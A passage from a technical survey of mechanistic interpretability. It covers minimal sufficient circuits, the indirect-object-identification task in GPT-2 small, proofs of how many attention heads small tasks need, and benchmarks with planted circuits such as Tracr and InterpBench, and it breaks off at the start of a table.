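On logical formulas with 14 variables and an average of 18.1 minimal solutions, this method found 12.1 of them. The best methods that reward each proposal separately found 4.3.

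Tsui and colleagues also searched Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 476 attention heads and MLP layers in total, for circuits that answer multiple-choice questions from ten subjects. They found an average of 8.9 circuits per subject. For three subjects whose circuits they mapped in full, they found 14, 10 and 8 circuits, which used 189, 230 and 136 different components respectively. Only 7, 15 and 10 of these components appeared in every circuit for their subject, so anyone who had found just one circuit would have had little idea which of its components were replaceable.

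However, the test was far from monotonic. When Tsui and colleagues added random components to circuits that passed, 83 percent of the enlarged circuits failed in Qwen3-1.7B and 56 percent failed in the larger Qwen3-8B. Counting a set as sufficient if any of its subsets passes restores monotonicity and leaves the subset-minimal circuits unchanged, but checking this requires a search through all the subsets. Tsui and colleagues therefore verified only that removing any single component makes a circuit fail. Their circuits are locally minimal and could contain much smaller sufficient circuits, as v1 to v5 do.

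### Smallest relative to what

Even a proved smallest circuit is smallest only under particular choices, and changing any of them can change the answer.

**Granularity.** Researchers have to decide what counts as a single component before they search, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out. Suppose we group the six nodes into three components: v1 with v2, v3 with v4, and v5 with v6. Only the middle component computes x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2, so it is now the unique smallest circuit. It does not contain v1, which was the unique smallest circuit before the grouping. A smallest circuit of attention heads may likewise leave out the neurons or edges that a finer search would select.

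**Ablation.** If we set the missing nodes to 1 instead of 0, v1 no longer passes, because the five 1s flip its output. The smallest circuits then have two nodes, and one of these circuits is v1 with v6, the node that never does anything. The replacement value also matters in the digit network. When Hadad and colleagues set missing neurons to zero, circuits needed 19.9 neurons on average. When the missing neurons could take any values they have on nearly identical images, 11.3 were enough, even though a verifier had to prove that the circuit held for all those values. Fewer were enough because the omitted neurons kept almost their true values, so they were not really missing.

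Raising the allowed difference between the circuit's and the model's outputs for the right digit from 0.5 to 3 reduced the average provable circuit from 22.0 neurons to 12.3. The choice of metric mattered just as much. Circuits needed 12.0 neurons to preserve half of the right digit's lead over the runner-up, and 28.1 to keep the error on all ten digits within a limit.

The smallest circuit depends on which inputs it must work for. If x1 is always 0, then v4 and v5 also equal x2, and the six-node network has three smallest circuits instead of one. If x2 is always 0, the empty circuit passes. In the digit network, the circuit roughly doubled in size, from 14.5 to 28.8 neurons, when it had to hold over ten times the distance.

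In Qwen3-1.7B, the circuits were much less sufficient for a subject as a whole than for the questions used to find them. Replacing every component makes the output diverge from the model's original predictions, and a circuit had to remove at least 80 percent of that divergence to pass. On new questions from the same subjects, the circuits removed only 38 percent on average, and ACDC's removed 42 percent.

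Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to make the result depend less on the choice of examples. They repeatedly delete a random share of the examples, run an existing search method on the rest, and record how often it selects each component or edge. If it selects an edge in more than a share τ of runs, the edge is in the circuit. If it rejects the edge in more than a share τ, the edge is out. Otherwise the method gives no verdict. With high confidence, these verdicts stay the same under any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

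r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(probability of deleting an example), rounded down

For example, deleting each example with probability 0.9 and setting τ to 0.95 protects against any five changes. On IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80 percent fewer edges than those from EAP-IG alone, at equal or better accuracy. The guarantee covers only the stability of the search method's results. If EAP-IG consistently leaves out an edge that the model uses, Anani and colleagues' procedure will certify that the edge is outside the circuit.

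## The smallest transformers that solve the task

Finding the smallest sufficient network means designing or training one for the task alone instead of searching inside an existing model. For a simplified version of IOI with a fixed sentence pattern, two attention heads in a single layer are enough, and one head is enough if it treats some names differently from others.

### Competition for attention

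Elhage and colleagues described one-layer transformers without MLPs as collections of *skip-trigrams*. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, change the score of C by a fixed amount". In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the IOI study, showed that such transformers can do things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Shlegeris's example has only four strings:

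ACQT, ADQF, BCQF, BDQT

The network reads the first three letters and has to predict the fourth. This is an XOR problem, because neither of the first two letters gives any information about the fourth without the other.

The third letter is always Q, so skip-trigrams can only add one amount for the first letter and another for the second. Let f and g be these amounts, measured as T's score minus F's. The four strings require

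f(A) + g(C) > 0 and f(B) + g(D) > 0
f(A) + g(D) < 0 and f(B) + g(C) < 0

Both lines add up to f(A) + f(B) + g(C) + g(D), which would have to be positive and negative at once.

A transformer with two heads can solve the problem. At the letter Q, they behave as follows:

| Head | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| B-detector | B if present, otherwise the second letter | nothing for B, T for C, F for D |
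| A-detector | A if present, otherwise the second letter | nothing for A, F for C, T for D |

On ACQ, the input contains no B, so the B-detector attends to C and writes T. The A-detector attends to A and writes nothing. On BCQ, the B-detector attends to B and writes nothing, while the A-detector attends to C and writes F.

The "otherwise" comes from how a head divides its attention. The head gives every position a score, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights add up to 1. If B scores 10 and C scores 0, B gets more than 99.99 percent of the attention the two share. C has the same score in ACQ and BCQ, but in BCQ it gets almost no attention because B scores so much higher. The effect of C therefore depends on the first letter, a dependence that a fixed table of skip-trigrams cannot express.

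*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves that a network of this kind cannot compute the XOR of two bits with a single head, however wide the network and however precise its arithmetic. A head's effect on T's score minus F's is a fraction. The numerator is a sum with one term per token, and the denominator is the total of the exponentiated scores. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the numerator determines whether the head favors T or F. The numerator has the same form as f + g, so assuming that it computes XOR leads to the same contradiction. Adding a second head gives a sum of two fractions with different denominators. Putting them over a common denominator multiplies terms from different tokens together, which makes XOR possible.

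The same argument extends to longer strings and shows that deciding whether k bits contain an odd number of ones takes exactly k heads in one layer. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) obtained the same count in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol found their main theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

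The smallest network need not be unique. Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, describe a different two-head solution to the XOR of two bits, in which one head computes AND and the other OR. A head can compute AND by attending to any 0 in the input and writing an output only when both bits are 1. Swapping the roles of 0 and 1 gives OR in much the same way. Since XOR equals OR minus AND, a linear readout can compute it from the two heads' outputs. This network and Shlegeris's can compute the same function with the same number of heads, so knowing that a network is minimal isn't enough to tell how it works.

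Training can also produce this kind of competition. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer network with two heads that has to output a number determined by which two of the digits 1 to 4 appear in its input. Each head learned to rank the digits and attend to the highest-ranked one present. One head's order was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other's was the reverse. When the first head attends to a 4, the input cannot contain a 2 or a 3, so the head can leave out the answers for pairs that include either digit, and the right answer is the only one that both heads support.

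But one head is enough for the same task if it has at least four dimensions, and the heads in this example had five each. The trained network used both heads because both were available. Training a small network to do a task therefore shows that its size is enough, but not that a smaller one would fail.

### A transformer for IOI built by hand

The IOI constructions and one-head arguments below are original worked examples, not results from the literature.

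Reduce the IOI sentence to three slots: a name, another name and a repetition of one of them. After "Mary John John" the answer is Mary, and after "Mary John Mary" it is John. A separator follows the third slot, and the network predicts the answer from there. Each slot's embedding is the sum of a vector for the name and a vector for the position, as in GPT-2. Two heads are enough:

- *Head A* gives half its attention to slot 1 and half to slot 2, and copies names with weight +2.
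- *Head B* gives all its attention to slot 3, and copies names with weight −2.

A name's logit changes by the attention it receives times the copying weight.

| | IO | S | Any other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Head B | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The right name always gets the highest score. With a vocabulary of six names, multiplying both weights by 5 gives the right name a probability of 97 percent. A real head cannot give a position exactly zero attention, but it can get as close to zero as needed.

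Head B lowers the score of whatever name is in slot 3, which is always the wrong answer in this template. No part of the network detects a repeated name, so on "Mary John Peter" it would lower Peter's score and leave Mary and John tied.

**One head that treats all names alike.** Let w1, w2 and w3 be the head's attention to the three slots, and suppose that it copies every name with the same positive weight. On "Mary John John", Mary's logit has to exceed John's, and on "Mary John Mary" the reverse. This requires

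w1 > w2 + w3 and w2 > w1 + w3

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 2·w3, which is impossible because attention weights cannot be negative. At best, such a head ignores slot 3 and attends equally to the other two, which leaves the two names tied.

A single head can still get the logit difference right by negative copying. Suppose it attends equally to all three slots and copies with weight −1. IO occurs once and gets −1/3, while S occurs twice and gets −2/3, so IO beats S on every sequence. But names that don't occur stay at 0 and beat both. The network would always rank a name that is not in the sentence highest, yet it would score 100 percent on a test that, like the usual IOI metric, compares only IO and S. Whether one head is sufficient therefore depends on whether IO has to beat only S or the rest of the vocabulary too.

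If a head's copying weights could depend on the slot, with +1, +1 and −2 in the three slots, it could attend equally to all of them and give IO +1/3, S −1/3 and every other name 0. These weights are a set of skip-trigrams, provided that each rule can specify where the earlier token occurred. With a fixed template, this skip-gram model can perform IOI, although Adhikari states that a skip-gram model cannot. An ordinary head cannot copy this way directly, because its input is the sum of a name vector and a position vector, so what it copies from a name is the same in every slot. It would need a separate vector for each combination of name and slot.

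**One head that treats names differently.** There is a way around this restriction. Number the names from 1 to 6, and let n1, n2 and n3 be the numbers in the three slots. The repeated name cancels, so the number of the right answer is always

IO = n1 + n2 − n3

A single head can compute this sum through its attention. It attends to each name in proportion to the name's number. What it writes depends only on the slot: +1 for slots 1 and 2, and −1 for slot 3. It also gives a fixed amount of attention to a marker at the start of the sequence, which supplies a constant. Suitable output weights then give each name m the logit

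logit(m) = [2m(n1 + n2 − n3) − m²] / (1 + n1 + n2 + n3)

The denominator is the same for all names, so only the bracket determines which name scores highest. It equals IO² − (m − IO)², which is largest when m is the right answer. For the names 2, 5, 2, the brackets for names 1 to 6 are 9, 16, 21, 24, 25 and 24, so name 5 has the highest score. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant brings the probability of the right answer as close to 1 as desired.

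One head is therefore enough in principle for this version of IOI, even if the network has to pick the answer from the whole vocabulary. But the one-head network is harder to understand than the two-head network, because its attention pattern encodes arithmetic on arbitrary numbers and its head does not copy names.

IOI is easier in this respect than a very similar task. *Two (narrow) heads are better than (an arbitrarily wide) one* studies *endpoint selection*, in which, as Hsu and Xu describe it, the network sees two items and a label that says which of them to output. After "Mary John 2", the answer would be John. One head cannot solve this at any width or precision, while two can. The label 2 makes Mary the answer if she came second and rules her out if she came first, and the label 1 does the reverse, so the task is an XOR. In IOI, the third slot contains the wrong answer itself instead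 of a position label.

### The networks that Adhikari trained

Adhikari trained small transformers on the three-slot version of IOI. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, a separator and the answer. With six names there are 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 sequences. The networks have no MLP layers and no normalisation, and their residual stream has eight dimensions.

With one head, the network gave each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about 50 percent. From the separator, the head attended about equally to the first two names and copied both. A single head can do no better than this tie if it copies all names alike. Adhikari concludes that one head cannot both identify the right name and pass it on. However, the experiment shows only that training did not find a one-head solution, and the numbered-names construction is such a solution and fits within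 eight dimensions. Training may miss it because it requires a precise relation between six attention scores and six pairs of output weights.

With two heads of four dimensions each, the network reached perfect accuracy. Adhikari split the final vector into the contributions of the two heads and compared them with the directions of the two names. Head 0's output was closest to the sum of the names, and Head 1's was closest to the right name minus the wrong one. Adding the two gives

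(IO + S) + (IO − S) = 2·IO

so the wrong name cancels. Head 0 resembles Head A in the hand-built network. Head B writes −2S, which is the same as (IO − S) − (IO + S), so it differs from a pure difference head. The trained Head 1 isn't one either, since Adhikari notes that its output also has a component along the sum.

Adhikari then replaced all the name embeddings with their average, so the heads had only positional information. Head 0 still attended to the first two slots, and Head 1 attended mainly to the third. The heads in the hand-built network divide the work in the same way, and the result suggests that training relied heavily on the fixed template.

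With real names, Head 1 gives on average half of its attention to slot 3 and about a quarter to each of the first two slots. When Adhikari separated the two orders, the head appeared to attend to slot 3 and to whichever earlier slot holds the right answer. Adhikari says it always does this.

This cannot hold for every sequence. In a one-layer network, a slot's attention score depends only on the name and position there and on the separator. "Mary John John" and "Mary John Mary" have the same first two slots, so the ratio of Head 1's attention on Mary in slot 1 to its attention on John in slot 2 is the same in both sequences. The head therefore cannot favour Mary in one sequence and John in the other.

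The reported pattern is an average over many pairs of names, and a ranking like the one in the digit network could produce it. Suppose that Head 1 attends to whichever of the two names ranks higher, and does so at slot 3 if that name occurs there. All the attention then goes to slot 3 if S ranks higher, and to the earlier slot that holds IO if IO ranks higher. Averaged over all pairs, half the attention falls on slot 3 and half on IO, as Adhikari observed. The attended slot would then indicate whether the correct answer is the lower-ranked name (slot 3) or the higher-ranked name (an earlier slot). Attention maps for individual pairs of names would show whether the trained network works this way.

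Adhikari also trained the two-head network without position embeddings. Its accuracy fell to about 70 percent, and it gave the right name a probability of about 67 percent. Without position embeddings, its output can depend only on how often each name occurs, which is twice for S, once for IO and never for the others. If the network treated all names alike, each logit would rise or fall steadily with this count, and IO's logit would always fall between that of S and those of the absent names. To reach 70 percent, the trained network must therefore treat some names differently.

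### One head in each of two layers

In another experiment, Adhikari placed one head in each of two layers, so that the second head could use the first head's output. This network performed about as well as the one with two heads in the same layer. The second head can use the first head's output to compute its queries, its keys or its values, which determine what it copies. Adhikari tested each use by subtracting the first layer's output from the input to only one of the three at a time.

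| Input without the first layer's output | Fall in accuracy | Sequences still correct, if all 60 were before |
|---|---|---|
| Query | about 100% | 0 |
| Values | about 93.33% | 4 |
| Keys | about 26.67% | 44 |

The first version of the paper describes this as composition "through query-value interactions", which matches the results. The abstract in the 2026 ACL proceedings instead has "primarily through query-key interactions", which fits poorly because the keys mattered least. If that phrase refers to the attention pattern as a whole, the large effect of the query supports it, but it still leaves out the values.

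The sizes of these drops are hard to interpret. Picking one of the six names at random would get about 10 of the 60 sequences right, so a score of 0 or 4 means that the ablation did more than remove information. The second head was trained with the first layer's output added to its input, and subtracting that output probably made the head produce systematic errors. Replacing the output with its average over the 60 sequences would be a less disruptive test.

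Like the two-layer network, GPT-2 small has heads, called S-inhibition heads, that influence the answer largely through the queries of later heads. But a one-layer version of the tiny network does equally well, so this similarity does not show that IOI requires such a step.

### What a tiny network says about GPT-2

The smallest network that solves a task sets a lower bound on the size of any network of the same architecture that solves it. For the three-slot version of IOI, this bound is one head, or two if the network treats all names alike. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, far more than this simplified task requires. This does not make 24 of them superfluous in GPT-2 small, because even the smallest sufficient subgraph has to use the heads that GPT-2 already has, and none of these needs to resemble Head A or Head B.

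The tiny networks also solve an easier problem than GPT-2 does. Adhikari included all 60 possible sequences in every training batch, so there were no new sequences to test on. The networks have more than 380 weights, enough to treat individual names or pairs as special cases. The clear division between a sum head and a difference head suggests that the two-head network did more than memorise the answers, but perfect accuracy on the training sequences doesn't show that it learned a general rule. Withholding some pairs of names during training would test whether it did.

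More importantly, the names in the tiny task are always in the same positions. They vary more in Wang and colleagues' sentences, and more still in ordinary text. Inserting one word before the repeated name would break Head B, because it attends to a fixed position instead of detecting the repetition. A language model has to detect which name is repeated before it can rule it out.

Finding a match at an unknown position can be much harder for a single layer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, study induction, in which a network repeats whatever followed the current token last time. They prove that for sequences of length n, a one-layer transformer needs

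number of heads × width × bits of precision ≥ constant × n

A two-layer transformer can do the same with a fixed number of heads and a fixed width, and its precision only has to grow with the logarithm of n.

The proof treats the network's computation as a message from one person, Alice, to another, Bob. Alice knows a list of k possible answers, each 0 or 1, and Bob knows which one the network should output. In a one-layer transformer, each head passes only a weighted average of Alice's tokens and their total weight to the final position. Alice can send Bob these numbers in a message whose length is proportional to heads × width × precision. If the network always gave the right answer, Bob could recover any of Alice's k bits from this message, so the message must contain at least k bits. A two-layer transformer avoids this limit because its first layer can label each answer with the token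 before it, as a previous-token head does.

This theorem does not apply directly to IOI, where the answer is the name that was not repeated. It also describes how model size must grow with input length and gives no minimum size for a sentence of 15 words. But GPT-2's circuit contains induction heads that do this kind of matching, and the theorem gives a reason why a model that reads text of any length would develop such steps across several layers, while a model trained only on three fixed slots does not need them.

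Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be overly complex because those models have to perform many tasks. That is plausible, and the evidence on copy suppression in GPT-2 supports it for at least one head. The tiny networks add little support, because they also differ from GPT-2 in their sentences, vocabulary, depth and training data. Adhikari leaves open how varied the sentences must become before two heads no longer suffice. One could find out by training the same small architecture on longer and less regular sentences, with no other tasks, and recording when it needs more heads or layers. If a network trained only on varied IOI sentences also learned to detect duplicates and worked in several steps, sentence variety would be enough to explain those parts of GPT-2's circuit.

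## Networks with a planted mechanism as tests of discovery methods

There is no answer key for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, so a circuit that researchers found by hand is commonly used as one. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, call the published circuits for IOI and two other tasks "ground truth" and score discovery methods by how well they recover them. A method then loses points for finding a component that the human researchers missed.

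This is a real danger for IOI. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, replaced components of GPT-2 small one at a time with their values on another sentence. On average, the model answered incorrectly 2.8 percent of the time when the replaced component was inside the published circuit and 0.9 percent when it was outside. These figures include the errors the intact model makes, which came to 0.7 percent on Wang and colleagues' sentences. But some components outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. Replacing the first MLP layer made the answer wrong 99.9 percent of the time, yet the answer key that Conmy and colleagues used to evaluate ACDC omits this layer.

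The alternative is to choose the mechanism first and then make a network that carries it out.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program written in RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP has two main kinds of operation. An *elementwise* operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, and becomes an MLP layer. A *select-aggregate* operation selects a set of positions for each position and averages a value over them, and becomes an attention head.

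Their main example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line makes each position select itself and all earlier positions. The third line averages the first line's values over the selected positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

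Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. Work out which values each node can take.
3. Translate each operation separately. Here the first line becomes an MLP. The other two lines become one head, with the selection in its query-key part and the averaging in its output-value part.
4. Assign these blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
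5. Give every variable its own directions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input encoding, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer. Because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers, the model also has an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing. The planted circuit runs from the tokens through the first MLP to the head in the second attention layer, and then to the output. The head also reads the positions.

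The edge that carries the positions belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling, as in Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer example.

The planted circuit is the one this model uses. It is also the model's smallest sufficient subgraph, if the positions count as part of the task. A smaller network would also suffice, because the input encoding already has a dimension that is 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and a head that averaged this dimension directly would not need the MLP.

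Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights, and no two of their variables share a direction. RASP also cannot express components that raise or lower a token's probability, as the heads in the IOI circuit do, so Tracr cannot plant a negative name mover.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting model reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. The model seems to have stored each token's target position as a single number instead of as one of several categories. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of the model, even though the training penalised differences at every layer.

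### Training a network to follow a program

InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues created, contains 86 small transformers that learned their weights by gradient descent. Of these, 85 follow RASP programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit. The training method, *strict interchange intervention training* (SIIT), requires a network to respond to interventions as the program would. Gupta and colleagues first match each part of the compiled model to a component in the same layer of a new network. The new network has up to four heads per layer, which leaves some components spare. Training then repeats three steps on pairs of inputs, a *base* and a *source*:

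1. Pick a part of the program. In both the program and the network, replace its value on the base with its value on the source. Adjust the network's weights so that the two outputs agree.
2. Pick a spare component and replace its value in the same way. Adjust the weights so that the network still gives the right answer for the base.
3. Run the base without any replacement and adjust the weights towards the right answer.

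Suppose the base is "x a c x" and the source is "a x a a". When `is_x` takes its source value, the program outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The network must output the same values when its matching MLP takes its source value. If a spare head takes its source value instead, the output must stay at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

An earlier version of the method lacked the second step, and spare components performed part of the computation. With that step, replacing a spare component changed at most 9 percent of outputs, and usually none, in the 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues evaluated most closely. The weights also look much more like those of a normally trained network than those of a compiled model do. For the fraction program, the KL divergence between the two weight distributions was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model.

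However, the second step replaces only one spare component at a time. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated all the spare components together, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63 to 100 percent. For the fraction program, no output stayed within 0.05 of the right answer, and 84 percent stayed within 0.25, a loose standard for a number between 0 and 1. So some planted circuits are not sufficient under mean ablation. Gupta and colleagues point out that ablating many components at once can produce activations unlike any the network normally has. Spare components might also compensate for one another, which replacing them one at a time would not reveal.

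For 69 later networks, they replaced a random half of the spare components at once, partly to discourage such backups. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes one of the things that make circuits in GPT-2 small hard to find.

### The planted IOI circuit

The IOI network has six layers with four heads each and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Its planted circuit has three steps. A duplicate token head finds where the repeated name first occurred, an S-inhibition head passes that name on, and a name mover raises the logits of all names except that one. Each step corresponds to a whole layer, so the answer key doesn't distinguish between heads in the same layer.

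Replacing one planted part made the answer wrong between 48 and 100 percent of the time, with a median of 99 percent. Replacing a spare part did so at most 0.1 percent of the time. The average in GPT-2 small, 2.8 percent, is far lower than for planted parts, partly because it mostly covers replacements of single heads rather than whole layers. GPT-2 small also has backup heads and parallel ways of detecting the repetition, while the planted circuit has one route, with no backups and no heads that oppose the answer.

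### How discovery methods score

The usual score is the *edge AUROC*, roughly the probability that a method ranks a random planted edge above a random edge that was not planted. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

Mueller and colleagues trained their own version of the IOI network for the MIB benchmark. EAP scored 0.73 on it, and EAP-IG scored 0.71 when it blended input embeddings and 0.81 when it blended activations at each layer. With only one network, the gap between 0.73 and 0.71 means little. Random scores gave 0.44. Exact patching of each edge did worst, at 0.28, although it did well on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues offer the same explanations for this as for its poor result on Qwen.

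Gupta and colleagues compared methods on 16 networks. ACDC scored significantly higher than EAP and than *subnetwork probing*, which learns a mask over nodes or edges. It was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues also found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks were perfect on the validation data. Small gradients would hurt EAP, which relies on a single gradient, so its poor result may be due as much to how the networks were trained as to the method.

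Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tried to extend InterpBench with 30 more programs. One program did not compile within the time limit, and 21 of the 29 trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left 8. Planting a circuit is therefore unreliable, at least with this training procedure, and the remaining networks may over-represent programs that are easy to plant. InterpBench is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of its networks because their circuits were the same as those of 8 others. Many of the programs only apply a function, such as doubling or squaring, to each token separately.

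They then reran the older methods on 16 networks, 15 from InterpBench and one new. Precision is the share of selected edges that are planted, and recall is the share of planted edges that the method selects. For both measures, a method could select at most as many edges as the planted circuit has. CMD measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's, so lower is better.

| Method | Edge AUROC (median) | Precision (median) | Recall (median) | CMD (mean) |
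|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.138 |

The AUROC overstates how well the methods find planted edges, because those edges are rare. Suppose a network has 262 edges, of which 15 are planted, and a method ranks 15 wrong edges first and the 15 planted ones next. Its AUROC is 232/247, or 0.94, but a circuit made of its top 15 edges would contain no planted edges. Even the best methods typically miss about 40 percent of the planted edges when they select as many edges as were planted.

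The table also shows that matching the model's behaviour is different from finding the planted edges. Subnetwork probing on edges has a much better CMD than EAP but lower precision and recall. A researcher who didn't know the planted edges would have only the CMD to compare the two methods, and would choose subnetwork probing even though it finds fewer of those edges.

Tan and colleagues' method learns from networks with known circuits to predict the planted edges in new networks. Its median AUROC was 0.946 across circuits of ten fixed sizes, but when it selected a circuit the same size as the planted one, it found only 46 percent of the planted edges. Such a method could also learn patterns that the planting procedure creates but that do not occur in natural models.

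### Minimal and in use at the same time

Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled models as a "minimum bar", since a method that fails on an easy case deserves suspicion. This is reasonable, but a failure is not conclusive. They acknowledge that a method might rely on features that only natural models have. A test network can also put a method at an unusual disadvantage, as the small gradients in InterpBench do.

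A method's success on these networks is harder to interpret than its failure. SIIT pushes the effect of every component outside the planted circuit towards zero, so the circuit contains nearly everything the network uses. Most planted components also have a large effect when replaced, so few could be removed. The planted circuit is therefore close to both the circuit in use and the smallest sufficient subgraph. Arad and colleagues describe the aim of circuit localisation as finding a "minimal set" of components "necessary" for a behaviour. In a planted network, roughly one set fits this description, but in a model with two parallel routes to the right answer, neither is necessary.

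One discovery method might always return a smallest sufficient subgraph, while another might always return the whole circuit in use. On the fraction program, both would return the MLP and the head and get a perfect score. On the made-up IOI model with routes A and B and the opposing component N, the first would return two components and the second would return all five. Tests on current planted networks would give almost no evidence that the two methods find different things.

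The match is not perfect even in InterpBench. In the network that copies its input, replacing one of the planted parts changes no outputs. A method that correctly leaves this part out of a smallest circuit therefore gets a lower recall score.

### A better test network

A more useful test network would contain two routes that can each do the task, a backup that contributes little until another component fails, and a component that lowers the correct answer's logit. That last component should help with a second task, as head 10.7 does on ordinary text, so that the network benefits from having it. Gupta and colleagues already suggest putting several circuits into one model.

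The answer key would need separate entries for the circuit in use and for every smallest sufficient subgraph. For the made-up IOI model, with sufficiency defined as preferring the right name, the results could look like this:

| Circuit returned | Share of the circuit in use | Smallest sufficient subgraph? |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | 40% | yes |
| A1, B1 | 40% | no |
| A1, A2, B1, B2 | 80% | no |
| All five | 100% | no |

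A single recall score cannot distinguish the first circuit, which solves the task, from the second, which does nothing.

SIIT could probably be adapted to plant such a mechanism. RASP cannot express the opposing component, but SIIT can plant programs that are not written in RASP, as it did in the IOI network. Training would have to replace random groups of planted parts together and require the logit difference that the made-up model gives, such as 3 with only route A intact or −2 with only N. It would also have to replace groups of spare components, so that the only redundancy is planted. This might be difficult, since many of Tan and colleagues' candidates failed a simpler check. But five planted parts have only 32 combinations, so one could test them all after training, before using the network to judge a discovery method.

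## Many small circuits inside one model

Gupta and colleagues trained their planted networks so that one circuit would account for nearly everything the network does, a pressure that ordinary training doesn't apply. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions and enumerated every candidate explanation of the trained networks. According to Makou and colleagues' summary, Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions: from a circuit to an algorithm that describes it, and from a proposed algorithm to a place in the network that implements it. Either way they found many answers, with several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of one circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under intervention. The number of answers rose sharply with the size of the network.

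A single circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose, in an example not taken from the cited work, that a network computes the XOR of two bits with two hidden neurons. Neuron h1 equals x1 + x2, neuron h2 is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the network answers 1 if h1 − 2·h2 is above 0.5. One researcher might conclude that the network counts the ones and subtracts two if it finds two. Another might conclude that h1 means "at least one", h2 means "both", and the network answers 1 when the first holds without the second. Copying either neuron's value from one input to another cannot distinguish the two interpretations, because when h2 is 1 the answer is always 0, and when h2 is 0 the answer depends only on whether h1 is above zero.

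### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They started from DiscoGP, which learns a switch for every edge and tests circuits with everything else at zero. They then added a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit they had already found:

overlap penalty = (1 / number of edges in the model) × Σ P(edge is switched on), summed over the edges of the earlier circuit

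A second search therefore pays for every old edge it keeps, and it takes a new one wherever that works about as well. For IOI, this gave two circuits:

| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that occur in either, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's 32,491 edges, so the overlap is about twice the chance level, though still very small. On eight other tasks, mostly grammatical, the paired circuits overlapped by 5.1 to 11.0 percent, and every circuit scored at least 91 percent.

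Much of the difference between the circuits comes from the penalty. Two ordinary DiscoGP runs with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5 percent on IOI. The 4.1 percent pair is also an extreme case, since the first two circuits in a longer series of runs with the penalty overlapped by 12.9 percent.

The two circuits share more of their components than of their edges. Their components overlap by 64.2 percent, though some of that overlap comes from the circuits' size. Each touches about 70 percent of the components, and two random selections that large would overlap by 54 percent. Each circuit has less than 4 percent of the edges, but neither is small by number of components, as Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads is.

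Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are all active whenever the model performs the task, unlike backup heads that take over after damage. Their deletion results are evidence against this. Deleting circuit 1 leaves 1,193 of circuit 2's 1,289 edges (93 percent), but the model then answers correctly only 46.2 percent of the time. Deleting circuit 2 leaves 92 percent of circuit 1's edges, with much the same result. If the two were parallel routes like those in the made-up IOI model, the remaining circuit should still have performed the task.

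There are at least two possible explanations. The 96 shared edges may include something both circuits need, or a circuit that works in isolation may fail when the rest of the model is also running. The pair v2, v4 in the six-node XOR network fails in this second way, because v3 and v5 cancel it out in the full network. DiscoGP favours such circuits, since its objective rewards a circuit whose removal leaves the rest of the model performing at chance.

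### Twenty runs and what they share

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times, with and without the penalty.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
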